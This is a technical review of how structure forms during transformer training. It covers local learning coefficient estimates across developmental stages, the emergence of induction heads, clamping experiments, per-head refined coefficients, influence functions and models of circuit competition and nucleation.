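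Around step 900, the model's predictions came closest to the bigram statistics of the training text, within 0.3 nats of the best possible score. Only from then on did erasing its information about token positions affect the loss, and the model became better at completing words the tokeniser had split, such as "L-in-ux". The vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, which makes individual bigrams frequent. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this made the first plateau more prominent.

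Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the preceding token from step 6,500 to step 17,000. Two second-layer heads became induction heads after step 8,500, and the loss late in a text then fell relative to the loss early in it. This happened between about 0.9 and 1.7 billion tokens, which overlaps with the 1 to 3 billion range in Olsson's small models.

A stage in this sense need not be abrupt. The induction circuit forms over a fifth of the run, from step 6,500 to step 17,000. The plateaus mark pauses between changes, so an abrupt transition would lie inside a stage rather than at its boundary.

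Hoogland and colleagues trained five runs from different seeds. The first four stages appeared in all five runs, and the last stage split into two in three of them. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which studies the same stages, still lists the main changes after step 17,000 as undetermined.

Some boundaries are better supported than others. At steps 6,500 and 8,500 the estimate switches between rising and falling, so its slope must pass through zero. At steps 900 and 17,000 the estimate rises both before and after the boundary, which is marked only because the slope drops below a chosen tolerance. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the division also depends on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the use of logarithmic time.

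### How much the estimate adds to the loss

Because the estimator is $n\beta$ times the gap between the average perturbed loss $\langle L\rangle$ and the checkpoint's own loss $L$, the estimate rises whenever $L$ falls and $\langle L\rangle$ does not. Rearranging the formula separates the two:

$$\Delta\langle L\rangle=\Delta L+\frac{\Delta\hat\lambda}{n\beta}.$$

Hoogland and colleagues used $n\beta=21.7$ for the language model. While the induction heads formed, $\Delta\langle L\rangle$ was therefore $-0.40+8.62/21.7$, which is zero to two decimal places. The model improved by 0.40 nats, but the perturbed model did not improve at all. (This calculation assumes that the loss on test data and on the sampler's data changed equally, which is reasonable for a model that sees each text only once.)

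The rise in the LLC during this stage is weak evidence of anything beyond the drop in loss, because any skill that the perturbations destroy would raise the estimate by the same amount per nat. The dip between steps 6,500 and 8,500 is more informative because it does not follow from the loss. In that stage the perturbed loss fell by 0.25 nats while the unperturbed loss fell by only 0.18 nats, so the model became more robust to this kind of noise.

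### Heads compose before behaviour changes

An induction head relies on composition: its keys have to use what a previous-token head has written into the residual stream. Hoogland and colleagues measured this directly from the weights, with the score

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}\,W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}.$$

$W_{OV}$, the product of the first-layer head's output and value matrices, determines what that head writes. $W_{QK}$, which combines the second-layer head's query and key matrices, determines what that head attends to. The score is high if the second head reads from the directions the first head writes to.

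The two future induction heads began composing with first-layer heads near step 900, more than 7,000 steps before they showed the induction attention pattern. At first they composed unselectively. They kept composing with the two future previous-token heads, but their composition scores with the other first-layer heads later declined.

The foundations of the circuit clearly formed in the weights long before the skill appeared. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that they formed before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. That is slightly too strong, since some first-layer heads already attended a little more to the preceding token between steps 900 and 6,500.

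More than one explanation fits this kind of gradual build-up. In the two-weight model of a saddle passage, the product of the weights grows exponentially from the start, while the loss hardly changes until the product is large. Early composition may be the same process in a real network. To show that the later circuit depends on early composition, one would have to remove it and see whether the induction heads are delayed.

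### A coefficient that falls

Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, both the loss and the estimated LLC fell. This is hard to reconcile with the free energy formula. If its smaller terms are ignored, the formula allows a Bayesian transition to a lower loss only if the LLC rises, because the posterior should favour a solution that is both simpler and better from the start. The falling LLC also fits poorly with saddle-to-saddle theory, in which training moves from simpler solutions to more complex ones. Hoogland and colleagues call a full theoretical account of such stages an open problem.

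The conflict is less severe if the formula describes only which solutions are preferred, not when training reaches them. Gradient descent may reach a simpler and better solution late because no path led there earlier.

The dip of 1.6 is also small. Each direction in which the loss is quadratic contributes one half to the LLC, so the dip corresponds to about three such directions in a model with millions of weights. A change in slope could produce the same dip, because a remaining slope $g$ lowers the estimate by $(n\beta g)^2/\gamma$. With $n\beta=21.7$ and a pull of strength $\gamma=100$ back to the checkpoint, this is $4.7g^2$, so a slope of 0.58 is enough to lower the estimate by 1.6. Measuring the slope at the same checkpoints would help determine whether the model really became simpler.

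Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer model, whose LLC estimate fell between steps 400 and 900, shortly before a bump in its loss. A one-layer model cannot form an ordinary induction circuit, so a dip in the estimate is not specific to that circuit's formation, even where the two coincide.

### Simplification in a regression transformer

The LLC fell much further in a second experiment, which used a two-layer transformer with MLPs, four heads per layer and 51,717 parameters. Each sequence contains up to eight examples of a linear relation $y=t\cdot x+\text{noise}$, with a new random four-dimensional vector $t$ for every sequence, and the model predicts $y$ for the latest $x$. The last column of the table uses the same rearrangement as before, with $n\beta=66.7$ for this experiment.

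| Steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Implied change in perturbed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | 0.00 |
| 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | +0.02 |
| 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | −0.25 |
| 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | −0.71 |
| 320,000–500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | +0.02 |

In the first 1,000 steps, the model learned to predict values close to zero regardless of the examples. This is the best guess without context, because the vectors $t$ average to zero. By step 40,000 it had learned to infer the relation from the examples. The estimated LLC rose steeply in both stages, almost exactly in proportion to the fall in the loss.

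From step 40,000 to step 320,000, the loss hardly changed while the LLC estimate fell by 56. Over the same steps, many of the weights that scale individual coordinates before the output layer shrank to nearly zero, and the model's prediction came to depend on only a few coordinates. When a scaling weight and its offset are both exactly zero, the output weights for that coordinate can take any value without affecting the loss. Each weight freed in this way lowers the LLC by one half if the loss was previously quadratic in it. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this effect explains part of the fall. The argument strictly requires exact zeros, and they do not know how small the weights must be for it to apply in practice.

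This model was trained without weight decay or any other explicit regularisation, so the optimiser itself must have favoured the simplification. The simplification made the model worse on inputs much larger than those it normally received in training, although its performance on typical sequences continued to improve.

Here the estimate adds information to the loss curve, which clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 but not the later ones. The largest eigenvalues and the trace of the Hessian, which measure ordinary curvature, showed only one of the four boundaries. The stages were nearly identical across five seeds. The small rise in the estimate after step 320,000 means little because repeated estimates for the same checkpoint typically differed by about 4.

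### Degeneracy across a stage and at a bifurcation

Hoogland and colleagues motivate their work partly by bifurcation theory. They note, however, that they study how degeneracy changes during a stage, whereas bifurcation theory is more concerned with degeneracy at the boundary between stages.

The pitchfork shows what this means. The equation $\dot x=rx-x^3$ describes motion downhill on the potential

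$$V(x)=-\tfrac r2x^2+\tfrac14x^4 .$$

If $r$ is negative, the minimum at zero is quadratic and its LLC is 1/2. If $r$ is positive, there are two minima, both quadratic with an LLC of 1/2. The quadratic term vanishes only at $r=0$, leaving $x^4/4$, which has an LLC of 1/4. A bifurcation can therefore make the LLC dip at a single value of the control parameter, with the same LLC on either side. But when a network starts to use a previously idle head, the LLC is higher afterwards than before, and the change need not involve a special point like $r=0$.

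A dip of 1/4 would not be visible in the LLC curves of the two transformers, because it is far smaller than the noise in the regression estimates. There is also no obvious control parameter, since the loss surface stays the same throughout a run. These experiments therefore neither support nor rule out a bifurcation during the formation of the induction circuit.

### Single heads and kinds of data

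A single local learning coefficient for a whole network cannot show which part of the network changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) refined the estimate for the same language model by perturbing the weights of one attention head while holding all other weights fixed, and by measuring the resulting loss on selected kinds of text, such as computer code.

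The estimates for individual heads do not add up to the LLC of the network. In the two-weight loss $\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$, each weight has an LLC of 1/2 when the other is fixed, but the pair has an LLC of only 1/2, because a change in one weight can compensate for a change in the other. A refined LLC measures how precisely a head's weights must be set when the rest of the network is fixed.

The curves for the 16 heads were similar early in training and later diverged. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a standard clustering method, and the groups matched an independent classification of the heads by what they did. Induction heads and heads that follow other simple rules had relatively low values. Heads that memorise many multigrams (common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps) had the highest values. In the second layer, a head's final value increased with the number of multigrams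 it had memorised. This is good evidence that the refined LLC measures something like the length of the description a head's behaviour requires.

On code, the estimates were higher for the induction heads and lower for the second-layer multigram heads. Wang and colleagues had predicted this because code repeats variable names and syntax but lacks many multigrams of ordinary prose. The two induction heads had nearly identical values on the full training data, but one had a clearly higher value on code. Wang and colleagues then removed each head in turn and looked at the tokens whose loss rose most. For the head with the higher value on code, more of these tokens were in patterns with punctuation and special characters.

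Wang and colleagues' most convincing use of the method led them to a previously undescribed circuit. They reasoned that heads might have to give up simple multigrams when the two layers began to cooperate on more complex ones. To test this, they measured the refined LLC on data generated by a one-layer transformer, which can produce only simple patterns. The estimates began to diverge from those on real text around steps 6,500 to 8,500. The relative fall was large for the first-layer multigram heads, which was surprising because these heads seemed to do the same job throughout.

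One second-layer head specialises in matching brackets. When Wang and colleagues disrupted only the input this head received from the first-layer multigram heads, its performance on nested brackets worsened from about the point in training where the refined LLC estimates had suggested a change of function. The intervention confirmed that change. Composition between the multigram heads of the two layers also increased from about step 8,500.

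This result may also explain the earlier dip in the whole network's LLC, because heads that forget memorised sequences need less precise weights. But Wang and colleagues measured the relative decline on artificial data and in individual heads, so it is unclear how much of the dip forgetting explains. Some of the forgetting happened after step 17,000 and is one of the few known changes in the model's last stage.

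### A general solution that disappears

In Hoogland and colleagues' regression experiment, the transformer had to infer a new relation from every sequence. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, instead drew the vectors $t$ from a fixed list of $M$. They trained a separate two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters for each of many values of $M$.

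This gives a model two sensible strategies. It can memorise the list and average its entries, giving each a weight that depends on how well it fits the $k-1$ examples seen so far:

$$\hat t=\frac{\sum_{m}w_m t_m}{\sum_{m}w_m},\qquad w_m=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j<k}(y_j-t_m\cdot x_j)^2\Bigr).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The model can instead ignore the list and use ridge regression, a form of least squares that favours small vectors and also works for relations that never occurred in training. Memorising always gives the lowest possible loss on the training distribution, but its advantage shrinks as the list gets longer.

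With up to 128 vectors, the fully trained models behaved as if they had memorised the list. With 362 or more, they used something close to ridge regression, and with 182 or 256 their behaviour was in between. For lists of 16 to 128 vectors, the error on new relations first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again, as the models approached a general solution and later moved to a specialised one. The researchers confirmed this by comparing the models' predictions with those of the two strategies at successive checkpoints.

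Carroll and colleagues attribute the detour to a changing trade-off between loss and complexity. If ridge regression has a higher loss but a lower LLC than memorisation, the free energy formula favours ridge regression at small sample sizes and memorisation at large ones. For very short lists, memorisation should have both a lower loss and a lower LLC, so there is no reason for a detour. For very long lists, the difference in loss is so small that the switch to memorisation should come extremely late.

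The estimates partly support this account. The LLC of the memorising models increased with the list's length and overtook that of ridge regression at about the lengths where the detour began. But it stopped rising above 32 vectors, which Carroll and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that the models may have only partly learned the memorising strategy. They also measured only fully trained models, so their LLC for the temporary solution comes from models that settled on ridge regression after training with many more relations, not from the checkpoints at which a model temporarily resembled it.

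The formula also implies that every model with a finite list should eventually memorise it. But models with 362 or more vectors never switched from ridge regression to memorising during training. They may have needed more time or more capacity, or the free energy may not determine what gradient descent does. Carroll and colleagues leave the explanation open.

A different theory does not involve degeneracy. In a simplified model of a related classification task by Nguyen and Reddy (2024), the network first relies on its context because it learns to do so faster, and regularisation of the induction mechanism can later weaken that strategy. One could separate the effects of speed and complexity by comparing two solutions where the more complex one is learned faster.

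### Influence between training examples

When a model changes strategy, the same training example can have a different effect from before. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, measure this with the Bayesian influence function. It is the rate at which the expected loss on example $j$ changes when example $i$ gets more weight, and it equals a covariance:

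$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j)=-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\ell_j).$$

Here $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$ are the losses on the two examples as the model's weights vary over the posterior. If the two losses rise and fall together, giving example $i$ more weight lowers the loss on $j$, so the influence is negative and $i$ is helpful. In practice, Lee and colleagues sample weights around a checkpoint, much as in LLC estimation.

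Suppose the posterior is split between two solutions with probabilities $\pi$ and $1-\pi$, and moving from one to the other changes the expected losses by $d_i$ and $d_j$. The covariance then contains an extra term,

$$\pi(1-\pi)\,d_i\,d_j ,$$

besides the average covariance within each solution. This term is greatest when the split is even. With $d_i=2$ and $d_j=1$, it is 0.5 at an even split and 0.18 when one solution holds 90 per cent of the probability. Lee and colleagues predict that influence can peak or change sign at a transition, most strongly for the examples on which the two solutions disagree most.

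They tested this on a linear network with two weight matrices that learns the properties of plants and animals. Such a network first separates plants from animals, then mammals from birds. Training on "dog" at first helped the network with "sparrow", since both are animals, and later hurt it when it had to tell mammals from birds. The influence peaked as each distinction was being learned. Retraining without "dog" produced a similar pattern. In another test, Lee and colleagues removed examples only for short periods, and the effect was largest when they did so at the peak.

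The retraining experiments provide causal evidence that the effect of an example depends on when the network sees it, but they do not confirm the argument from a split posterior. In Ziyin and Ueda's analysis, a linear network with one hidden layer goes through a continuous transition, with no separate solutions for the posterior to split between. Lee and colleagues' formulas for gradient training of this network also produce the peaks from the growth of its modes alone. And if the sampler stays near one checkpoint, it may never reach the other solution.

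Lee and colleagues report that, in language models, the influence between tokens in induction patterns, and between delimiters such as brackets, changes suddenly and non-monotonically in line with the known stages. This influence is a second signal that changes as induction heads form, and it also shows which tokens are involved.

### How far to trust the estimates

Hoogland and colleagues matched LLC curves with events they knew how to measure. They do not claim to have shown that changes in degeneracy cause changes in structure, or the reverse. Barez and colleagues say that the evidence for the LLC is still largely retrospective and that researchers have not yet shown that it can predict a transition. To test for causation, researchers could prevent first-layer heads from attending to the preceding token throughout training and check whether the dip before the induction stage disappears.

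There is a more basic question about what the estimates measure, because the sampler ran at a much higher temperature than the theoretical value. The recommended setting is $n\beta=n/\log n$, which is about 324,000 for the language model's 5 million training sequences. Hoogland and colleagues instead used their batch size of 100 as $n$ and obtained 21.7, which makes the sampler about 15,000 times hotter. They did this because, at the recommended temperature, the sampler needs tiny steps to remain stable, and therefore larger batches and longer runs. Even with the hotter sampler, estimating the LLC at all checkpoints took about 200 GPU hours, compared with about 6 for training the model.

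The estimates for the language model were around 100. At $n\beta=21.7$, an estimate of 100 means that the perturbations raised the loss by 4.6 nats on average, which is more than training had lowered it. The LLC describes the limit as the rise in loss approaches zero. At this temperature, a direction contributes its full value of one half only if its curvature is well above $\gamma/(n\beta)=4.6$, compared with 0.0003 at the recommended temperature. The published curves are better understood as a measure of how much of the model's performance survives strong noise than as estimates of the quantity in Watanabe's formula. They can still reveal changes in the network, but they provide little information about the free energies of its solutions.

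The estimate also depends on how strongly the sampler is pulled back to the checkpoint. If the pull is too weak, the sampler escapes to better solutions and the estimate can become negative. Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier. *Embryology of a Language Model* uses a pull of 300 and an $n\beta$ of 30 in its related measurements, so its results describe a somewhat different scale. Hoogland and colleagues also reuse the same random noise at every checkpoint. This makes the curves smoother without changing their overall shape, so a smooth curve is not evidence that the individual values are accurate.

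Wang and colleagues accept that they cannot guarantee that the LLC values are accurate, and rely only on their order, such as which of two heads has the higher LLC. The clusters of heads support this more limited use. For checkpoints that are not minima, Hoogland and colleagues speculate that the estimator might measure the LLC of some other function of the weights that has a critical point at the checkpoint, but nobody has identified such a function.

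In a 2026 forum post, a researcher tested the local learning coefficient (LLC) as a detector of circuits in the two-dimensional toy model of superposition. The effective rank, the number of dimensions the weights actually use, was expected to jump from about 1.81 to 2. With identical settings, only about a quarter of 20 seeds produced a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points of the same run. But the network had begun to represent its features much earlier, around step 700, and the change in the LLC accompanied only the later jump.

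The researcher then trained the network on denser data, for which it keeps two inputs and no transition occurs. The LLC drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting. Denser data probably also change the size of the loss and its gradients, so the two drifts are not directly comparable. Moreover, Hoogland and colleagues look for plateaus in the LLC curve, not total drift.

A single-author result on a network without attention is weak evidence of how often the LLC is misleading in transformers. The five language-model runs, for example, were much more alike than the 20 toy runs. But the general lesson still applies to transformers, because experiments on them contain similar cases. The estimate dipped in a one-layer model that could not form an induction circuit, and it fell by 56 in a regression model whose loss hardly changed. A change in the LLC is a reason to look for a new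 circuit, but confirming that one has formed requires measuring the attention heads.

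## How attention heads combine into an induction circuit

After the tokens A B C A, an induction circuit raises the probability of B, using two attention heads in different layers.

### The circuit on four tokens

In the first layer, the previous-token head at each position gives almost all its attention to the position just before it. At position 2, it copies information about A from position 1 and adds it to the residual stream. The vector at position 2 then encodes both its own token, B, and the previous token, A, in separate directions.

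| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | A | B | C | A |
| What the previous-token head adds | – | A | B | C |

In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 4 from the token there, A. Its keys come from what the previous-token head added, so the keys at positions 2, 3 and 4 represent A, B and C. The query matches the key at position 2, so the softmax gives that position most of the attention. The values come from each position's own token, so the head copies B to position 4, where it raises the score of B as the next token. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this form of composition K-composition, after the keys.

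Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, read this procedure directly from the weights of a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. They rewrote the weight matrices in terms of the tokens and positions they act on. Each matrix then consisted mostly of a single diagonal line of large entries. In the first layer, the line linked each position to the one before it. In the second, it linked the query to the token the first head had retrieved.

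Language models use more heads for induction. *Embryology of a Language Model* also counts a head that attends to the current token as part of the circuit in the small model that Hoogland's group trained. For large models with MLPs, Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their copying behaviour, because the weights were much harder to analyse. A head in a large model may therefore be called an induction head without working exactly as described here.

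### Why one part achieves little alone

Suppose we rate from 0 to 1 how well the first head attends to the previous token, how well the second head matches queries with keys, and how well the second head copies the result to the output. If the circuit's effect is the product of these three strengths, it is 0.001 when each strength is 0.1, 0.125 when each is 0.5, and 0.73 when each is 0.9. Doubling one strength while the others stay at 0.1 raises the effect only to 0.002.

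Multiplication alone makes the change only moderately abrupt. If all three strengths rose from 0 to 1 at a constant rate, the product would take half of the total time to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Gradient descent sharpens the rise because the gradient for each strength has the other two as factors. Training therefore passes a saddle, as it does in a linear network with three weight matrices. From strengths of 0.01, the plateau again lasts about 100 time units, but the product then goes from 10 to 90 per cent in only 2 time units.

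### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called clamping to find out which parts of the circuit delay each other's learning in a real transformer. Throughout training, the researchers replaced selected activations with the values a finished circuit would produce, and let gradient descent learn the rest.

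Their transformer had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a repeat of one of them, which the model had to label. The researchers drew the labels at random for every sequence, so the model had to use the context. Accuracy first plateaued at 50 per cent, where the model gave equal weight to the two labels in the context. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

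For the main clamping runs they used a circuit with a single second-layer head:

| Parts supplied from the start | Part left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| none | whole circuit | plateau, then abrupt drop |
| previous-token attention pattern | everything else | much the same |
| whole first-layer part | matching and copying | drop takes little more than a third of the time |
| copying | first-layer part and matching | short plateau, then a quick drop |
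| first-layer part and copying | matching | close to exponential decay |
| first-layer part and matching | copying | smooth exponential decay |

The group concluded that the abrupt transition comes from the interaction of three subcircuits: one in the first layer, one that matches queries with keys, and one that copies to the output. Earlier accounts had focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. The result is also consistent with the finding by Olsson's group that the transition still occurred in one-layer models when smeared keys supplied the previous-token step.

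Singh and colleagues describe the three subcircuits as evolving smoothly, but they showed this only for a subcircuit that learns while the others are already in place. They also took checkpoints from ordinary training, made the matching perfect at each one, and found that copying improved abruptly over the course of training. In ordinary training, therefore, the parts speed one another up, as the factors do in a saddle passage, and the transition is not the product of three smooth curves. Checkpoints can thus show when a part changed, but not whether it could have developed earlier with the other parts present.

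The parts also have to use the same directions in the residual stream. When the researchers gave a new network the trained first layer of another run, the second layer learned much faster if both runs had started from the same random weights. If the starting weights differed, the second layer had to learn which directions carried the information, so the researchers clamped activations rather than weights. Their first-layer clamp also kept the copied tokens separate from the original ones, which made the remaining task somewhat easier than in ordinary training.

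### Many heads, and the effect of data

In the full network, all eight second-layer heads became induction heads to some degree, and their contributions added up. The strongest head alone reached 98 per cent accuracy, and so did the other seven together. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and more than one of them fed into the same induction head.

A sum of gradual contributions cannot be the main cause of the transition here, though such a sum can change quickly, as in the experiments that Barez and colleagues describe. Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one second-layer head active, repeating this for each of the eight heads. The plateau and the abrupt drop remained in every case, but the drop came later, so the additional heads had made learning faster.

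Clamping also explained why some datasets delay the transition. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more possible labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the transition in the full network, although with some random seeds the network learned 15 labels as quickly as 10. The group suggests that a larger vocabulary may delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but did not test this.

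If the parts build up gradually, the transition should not require special training examples at the moment it happens. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) supports this. It found that the examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training. Influential examples from outside the transition window also worked when the researchers moved them into it, and the heads continued to develop with 95 per cent of the window's examples masked.

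### Which part comes first

Muşat and colleagues reduced the training of an induction circuit to three equations. In their simplified two-layer transformer, a sequence contains $N$ pairs of items and labels, followed by one item whose label the model must give. They proved that training from zero weights on unlimited data changes only 19 combinations of the weights, whatever the size of the model. In simulations, three of these combinations were enough to form the circuit: $\alpha$ for attention to the previous token, $\beta$ for matching, and $\gamma$ for copying to the output.

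If only these three can change, they always reach one half in the order $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$. Copying ($\gamma$) comes first because an untrained head returns the average of the context, which includes the correct label with a weight of about $1/(2N)$. The gradient for $\gamma$ is therefore proportional to $1/N$, so $\gamma$ takes a time proportional to $N$ to reach one half.

The model then learns matching from a weak signal: even with uniform attention, the first head passes a little information about each item to the label that follows it. This signal is of order $1/N$, which reduces the gradient for $\beta$ to order $1/N^2$. Once $\beta$ is large, the gradient for $\alpha$ becomes strong and $\alpha$ rises quickly. The whole circuit takes time proportional to $N^2$ to form, so doubling the number of pairs makes it take four times as long.

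In language models, previous-token heads seem to form before induction heads. In Hoogland's small model, they began to form about 2,000 steps earlier. This is probably because they help predict common phrases in ordinary text even without induction heads, whereas in the simplified task they are useful only as part of the induction circuit. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports induction at 23 billion tokens in OLMo 1B, an open language model, and previous-token attention at 117 billion. This order appears to be reversed, but the second figure marks when 30 heads attended strongly to the previous token, and the few that the circuit needs could have formed much earlier.

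### A plateau with a slight slope

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) studies transformers trained on sequences of ten symbols, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before, according to a fixed table called a Markov chain. If the model sees many different chains in training, it first predicts from how often each symbol has occurred in the sequence. It then abruptly forms a statistical induction head, which averages over all the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

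A rough calculation places the plateau at a saddle, where the loss depends only on the product of $\beta$, the strength of matching, and $\delta$, the strength of attention to the previous symbol. A more careful one finds a slight slope in both directions. Near the start, in a simplified transformer trained only to predict what follows a sequence of length $N$,

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F_1}{3N}.$$

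Here $H_N=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N$, which grows like $\log N$, and $I$ is a positive constant. $F_1$ is about 0.08 and measures how much more likely than chance the chain is to return to a symbol after two steps. This tendency gives previous-symbol attention a small advantage even before matching exists, so both strengths grow steadily from the beginning. When they are large enough for the softmax to concentrate attention, the loss drops sharply.

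To test this, Gibson and colleagues redrew the second-to-last symbol of each sequence at random, which removed the direct advantage but left the longer-range statistics intact. As predicted, $\beta$ still grew in proportion to time, while $\delta$ now grew with the square of time because it depended on $\beta$. This is strong evidence for the mechanism in their simplified model. The simplest saddle account also needs correcting, because the starting point is not exactly stationary and training can leave it without a random fluctuation.

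The predicted formation time is proportional to $N/\log N$ if the model trains only on the last position, and to $2N/(\log N)^2$ if it trains on all positions. Both grow much more slowly than $N^2$, probably because a longer Markov sequence contains more occurrences of the current symbol, and so more relevant evidence, whereas every additional pair in the item-label task is a distraction. The predicted scaling held in a standard transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent and a simple encoding of relative position, but not with more elaborate optimisers and position encodings.

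In ordinary text, longer contexts have yet another effect. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small language models with different batch sizes $B$ and context lengths $C$. The number of updates before induction heads formed followed

$$U\approx\frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}} .$$

For batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads did not form.

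| Setting | Formation time | Effect of lengthening the context from 256 to 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Item-label pairs (Muşat and colleagues) | $N^2$ | 16 times as long |
| Markov chains, last position only (Gibson and colleagues) | $N/\log N$ | 3.2 times as long |
| Markov chains, all positions (Gibson and colleagues) | $2N/(\log N)^2$ | 2.6 times as long |
| Ordinary text, fixed batch size (Aoyama and colleagues) | $C^{-0.62}$ | 0.42 times as many updates, but 1.7 times as many tokens |

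A longer context gives a language model more predictions to learn from in each update and more repeated word pairs. Aoyama and colleagues separated the two effects by varying the share of texts with repeated pairs at a fixed context length. More repetition made the attention pattern rise more steeply but had no significant effect on when the rise began. They report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts. Part of this agreement is automatic, because both counts are a number of updates multiplied by the same batch and context sizes.

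### Circuits that compete for the same task

When the training data contains few Markov chains, a model can memorise them all and then only has to recognise which one produced a sequence. Gibson and colleagues found that below about 94 chains, their transformer memorised the chains and never formed an induction head. Above that number, the induction head formed first and memorisation later replaced it. They estimate by extrapolation that this replacement stops at about 7,000 chains, probably because the network cannot store and retrieve that many.

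They attribute the lower threshold to a race between memorising the chains and forming an induction head. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, but memorising more chains takes longer. Whichever circuit first predicts well gets more weight in the output, which reduces the gradient for the other. Of 64 runs with 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and others still had not after 50,000 steps.

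Two interventions support the explanation. When the researchers weakened the gradient for previous-symbol attention, leaving the model's computation unchanged, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the model the chain's identity, which makes memorising easier, the threshold rose about tenfold.

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extended the earlier three-strength model to a broad class of tasks and added competing circuits. For a transformer with two layers and one head in each, 28 numbers describe the relevant weights. The four most important are the three strengths of the induction circuit and one for a memorised rule that predicts a token's usual successor without using the context.

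The memorised rule needs only one part and develops first. It then removes the error on every query it answers correctly, so those queries no longer train the induction circuit. If $f$ is the share of queries about rare tokens, and $v$ is the share of common-token queries whose answer differs from the usual one, the circuit's gradient shrinks to a fraction

$$f+(1-f)\,v$$

of its former size. With $f=v=0.1$, this leaves 19 per cent. The result assumes a large vocabulary and a fully learned memorised rule. Repetition has the opposite effect: if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times in a much longer context, the gradient is about $b$ times as large.

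Induction circuits can also compete. In a transformer with three layers and one head per layer, a circuit can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied two of the starting strengths and recorded which circuit formed. The range of strengths that produced the circuit in layers 2 and 3 had sharp boundaries. There was no sharp boundary between the other two circuits, which share a previous-token head in layer 1.

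The circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a head start not only for its own parts but also for part of the circuit in layers 2 and 3. The researchers suggest that this part holds back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which would otherwise form. A small change in the starting weights can therefore decide which circuit forms. This is not a bifurcation, because the loss surface stays the same and only the starting point moves from one basin to another.

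The proof behind this reduction shows that a model whose weights start in the low-dimensional set stays there, but not that a model starting elsewhere approaches it. In the experiments, weights initialized randomly in the usual way did become aligned with the set during training.

### Circuits that share parts

A strategy that competes with an induction circuit can also help it form. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) changed the character task so that each character kept the same label throughout training, while the context still included an example of the queried character with its label. The model first copied the label with an induction circuit, then gradually switched to a mixed strategy in which it used its memory of the character's label to attend to that label in the context and copy it.

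To find out what had changed, the group combined the final second layer with first layers from earlier checkpoints. For checkpoints after the initial plateau, the combined models behaved almost exactly like the originals, so the second layer had hardly changed during the switch. The first-layer heads had gone from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

According to Singh and colleagues, the induction circuit could not form quickly by itself in this setting, and the slow development of the mixed strategy made its formation possible. The memorised rule that Musat's group analysed slows the circuit's formation because it answers the same queries without using any attention head. The mixed strategy, by contrast, builds second-layer heads that the induction circuit can also use. A part of the induction circuit that is useless until the circuit is complete may therefore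 still develop because something else uses it.

### Formation as a rare event

The slow-growth models imply that the parts strengthen a little at every step. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, proposes instead that the last missing parts have to align by chance at the same time. The model for this is nucleation, the process by which a crystal starts to grow in a liquid. Circuits form at the rate

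$$J=N\,\nu\,\sigma(c)\,e^{-\beta K}-D .$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of places where the circuit could form, $\nu$ is the number of attempts per step, and $\sigma(c)$ is the drive from a share $c$ of relevant training data. $K$ is the number of missing parts, and $D$ is the rate at which training destroys the circuit. If each part aligns with probability $p$ in an attempt, all $K$ align with probability $p^K$, which is $e^{-\beta K}$ with $\beta=\log(1/p)$.

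The derivation assumes that, before the circuit forms, training noise moves the weights around thoroughly enough near the old solution for the standard theory of rare escapes to apply. Dong states that this is unproved for transformers. Dong also assumes that partial progress does not accumulate and that the parts align roughly independently.

The best evidence comes from a task designed to meet the assumption about partial progress. The model has to determine whether an odd number of $K$ selected bits are 1. Knowing only some of these bits gives no information about the answer. Each additional bit made learning at least 11 times slower. Dong also trained models that already had some of the parts. With three parts missing, the median waiting times were 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps for circuits of three, four and five parts, so the number of missing parts mattered far more than the total.

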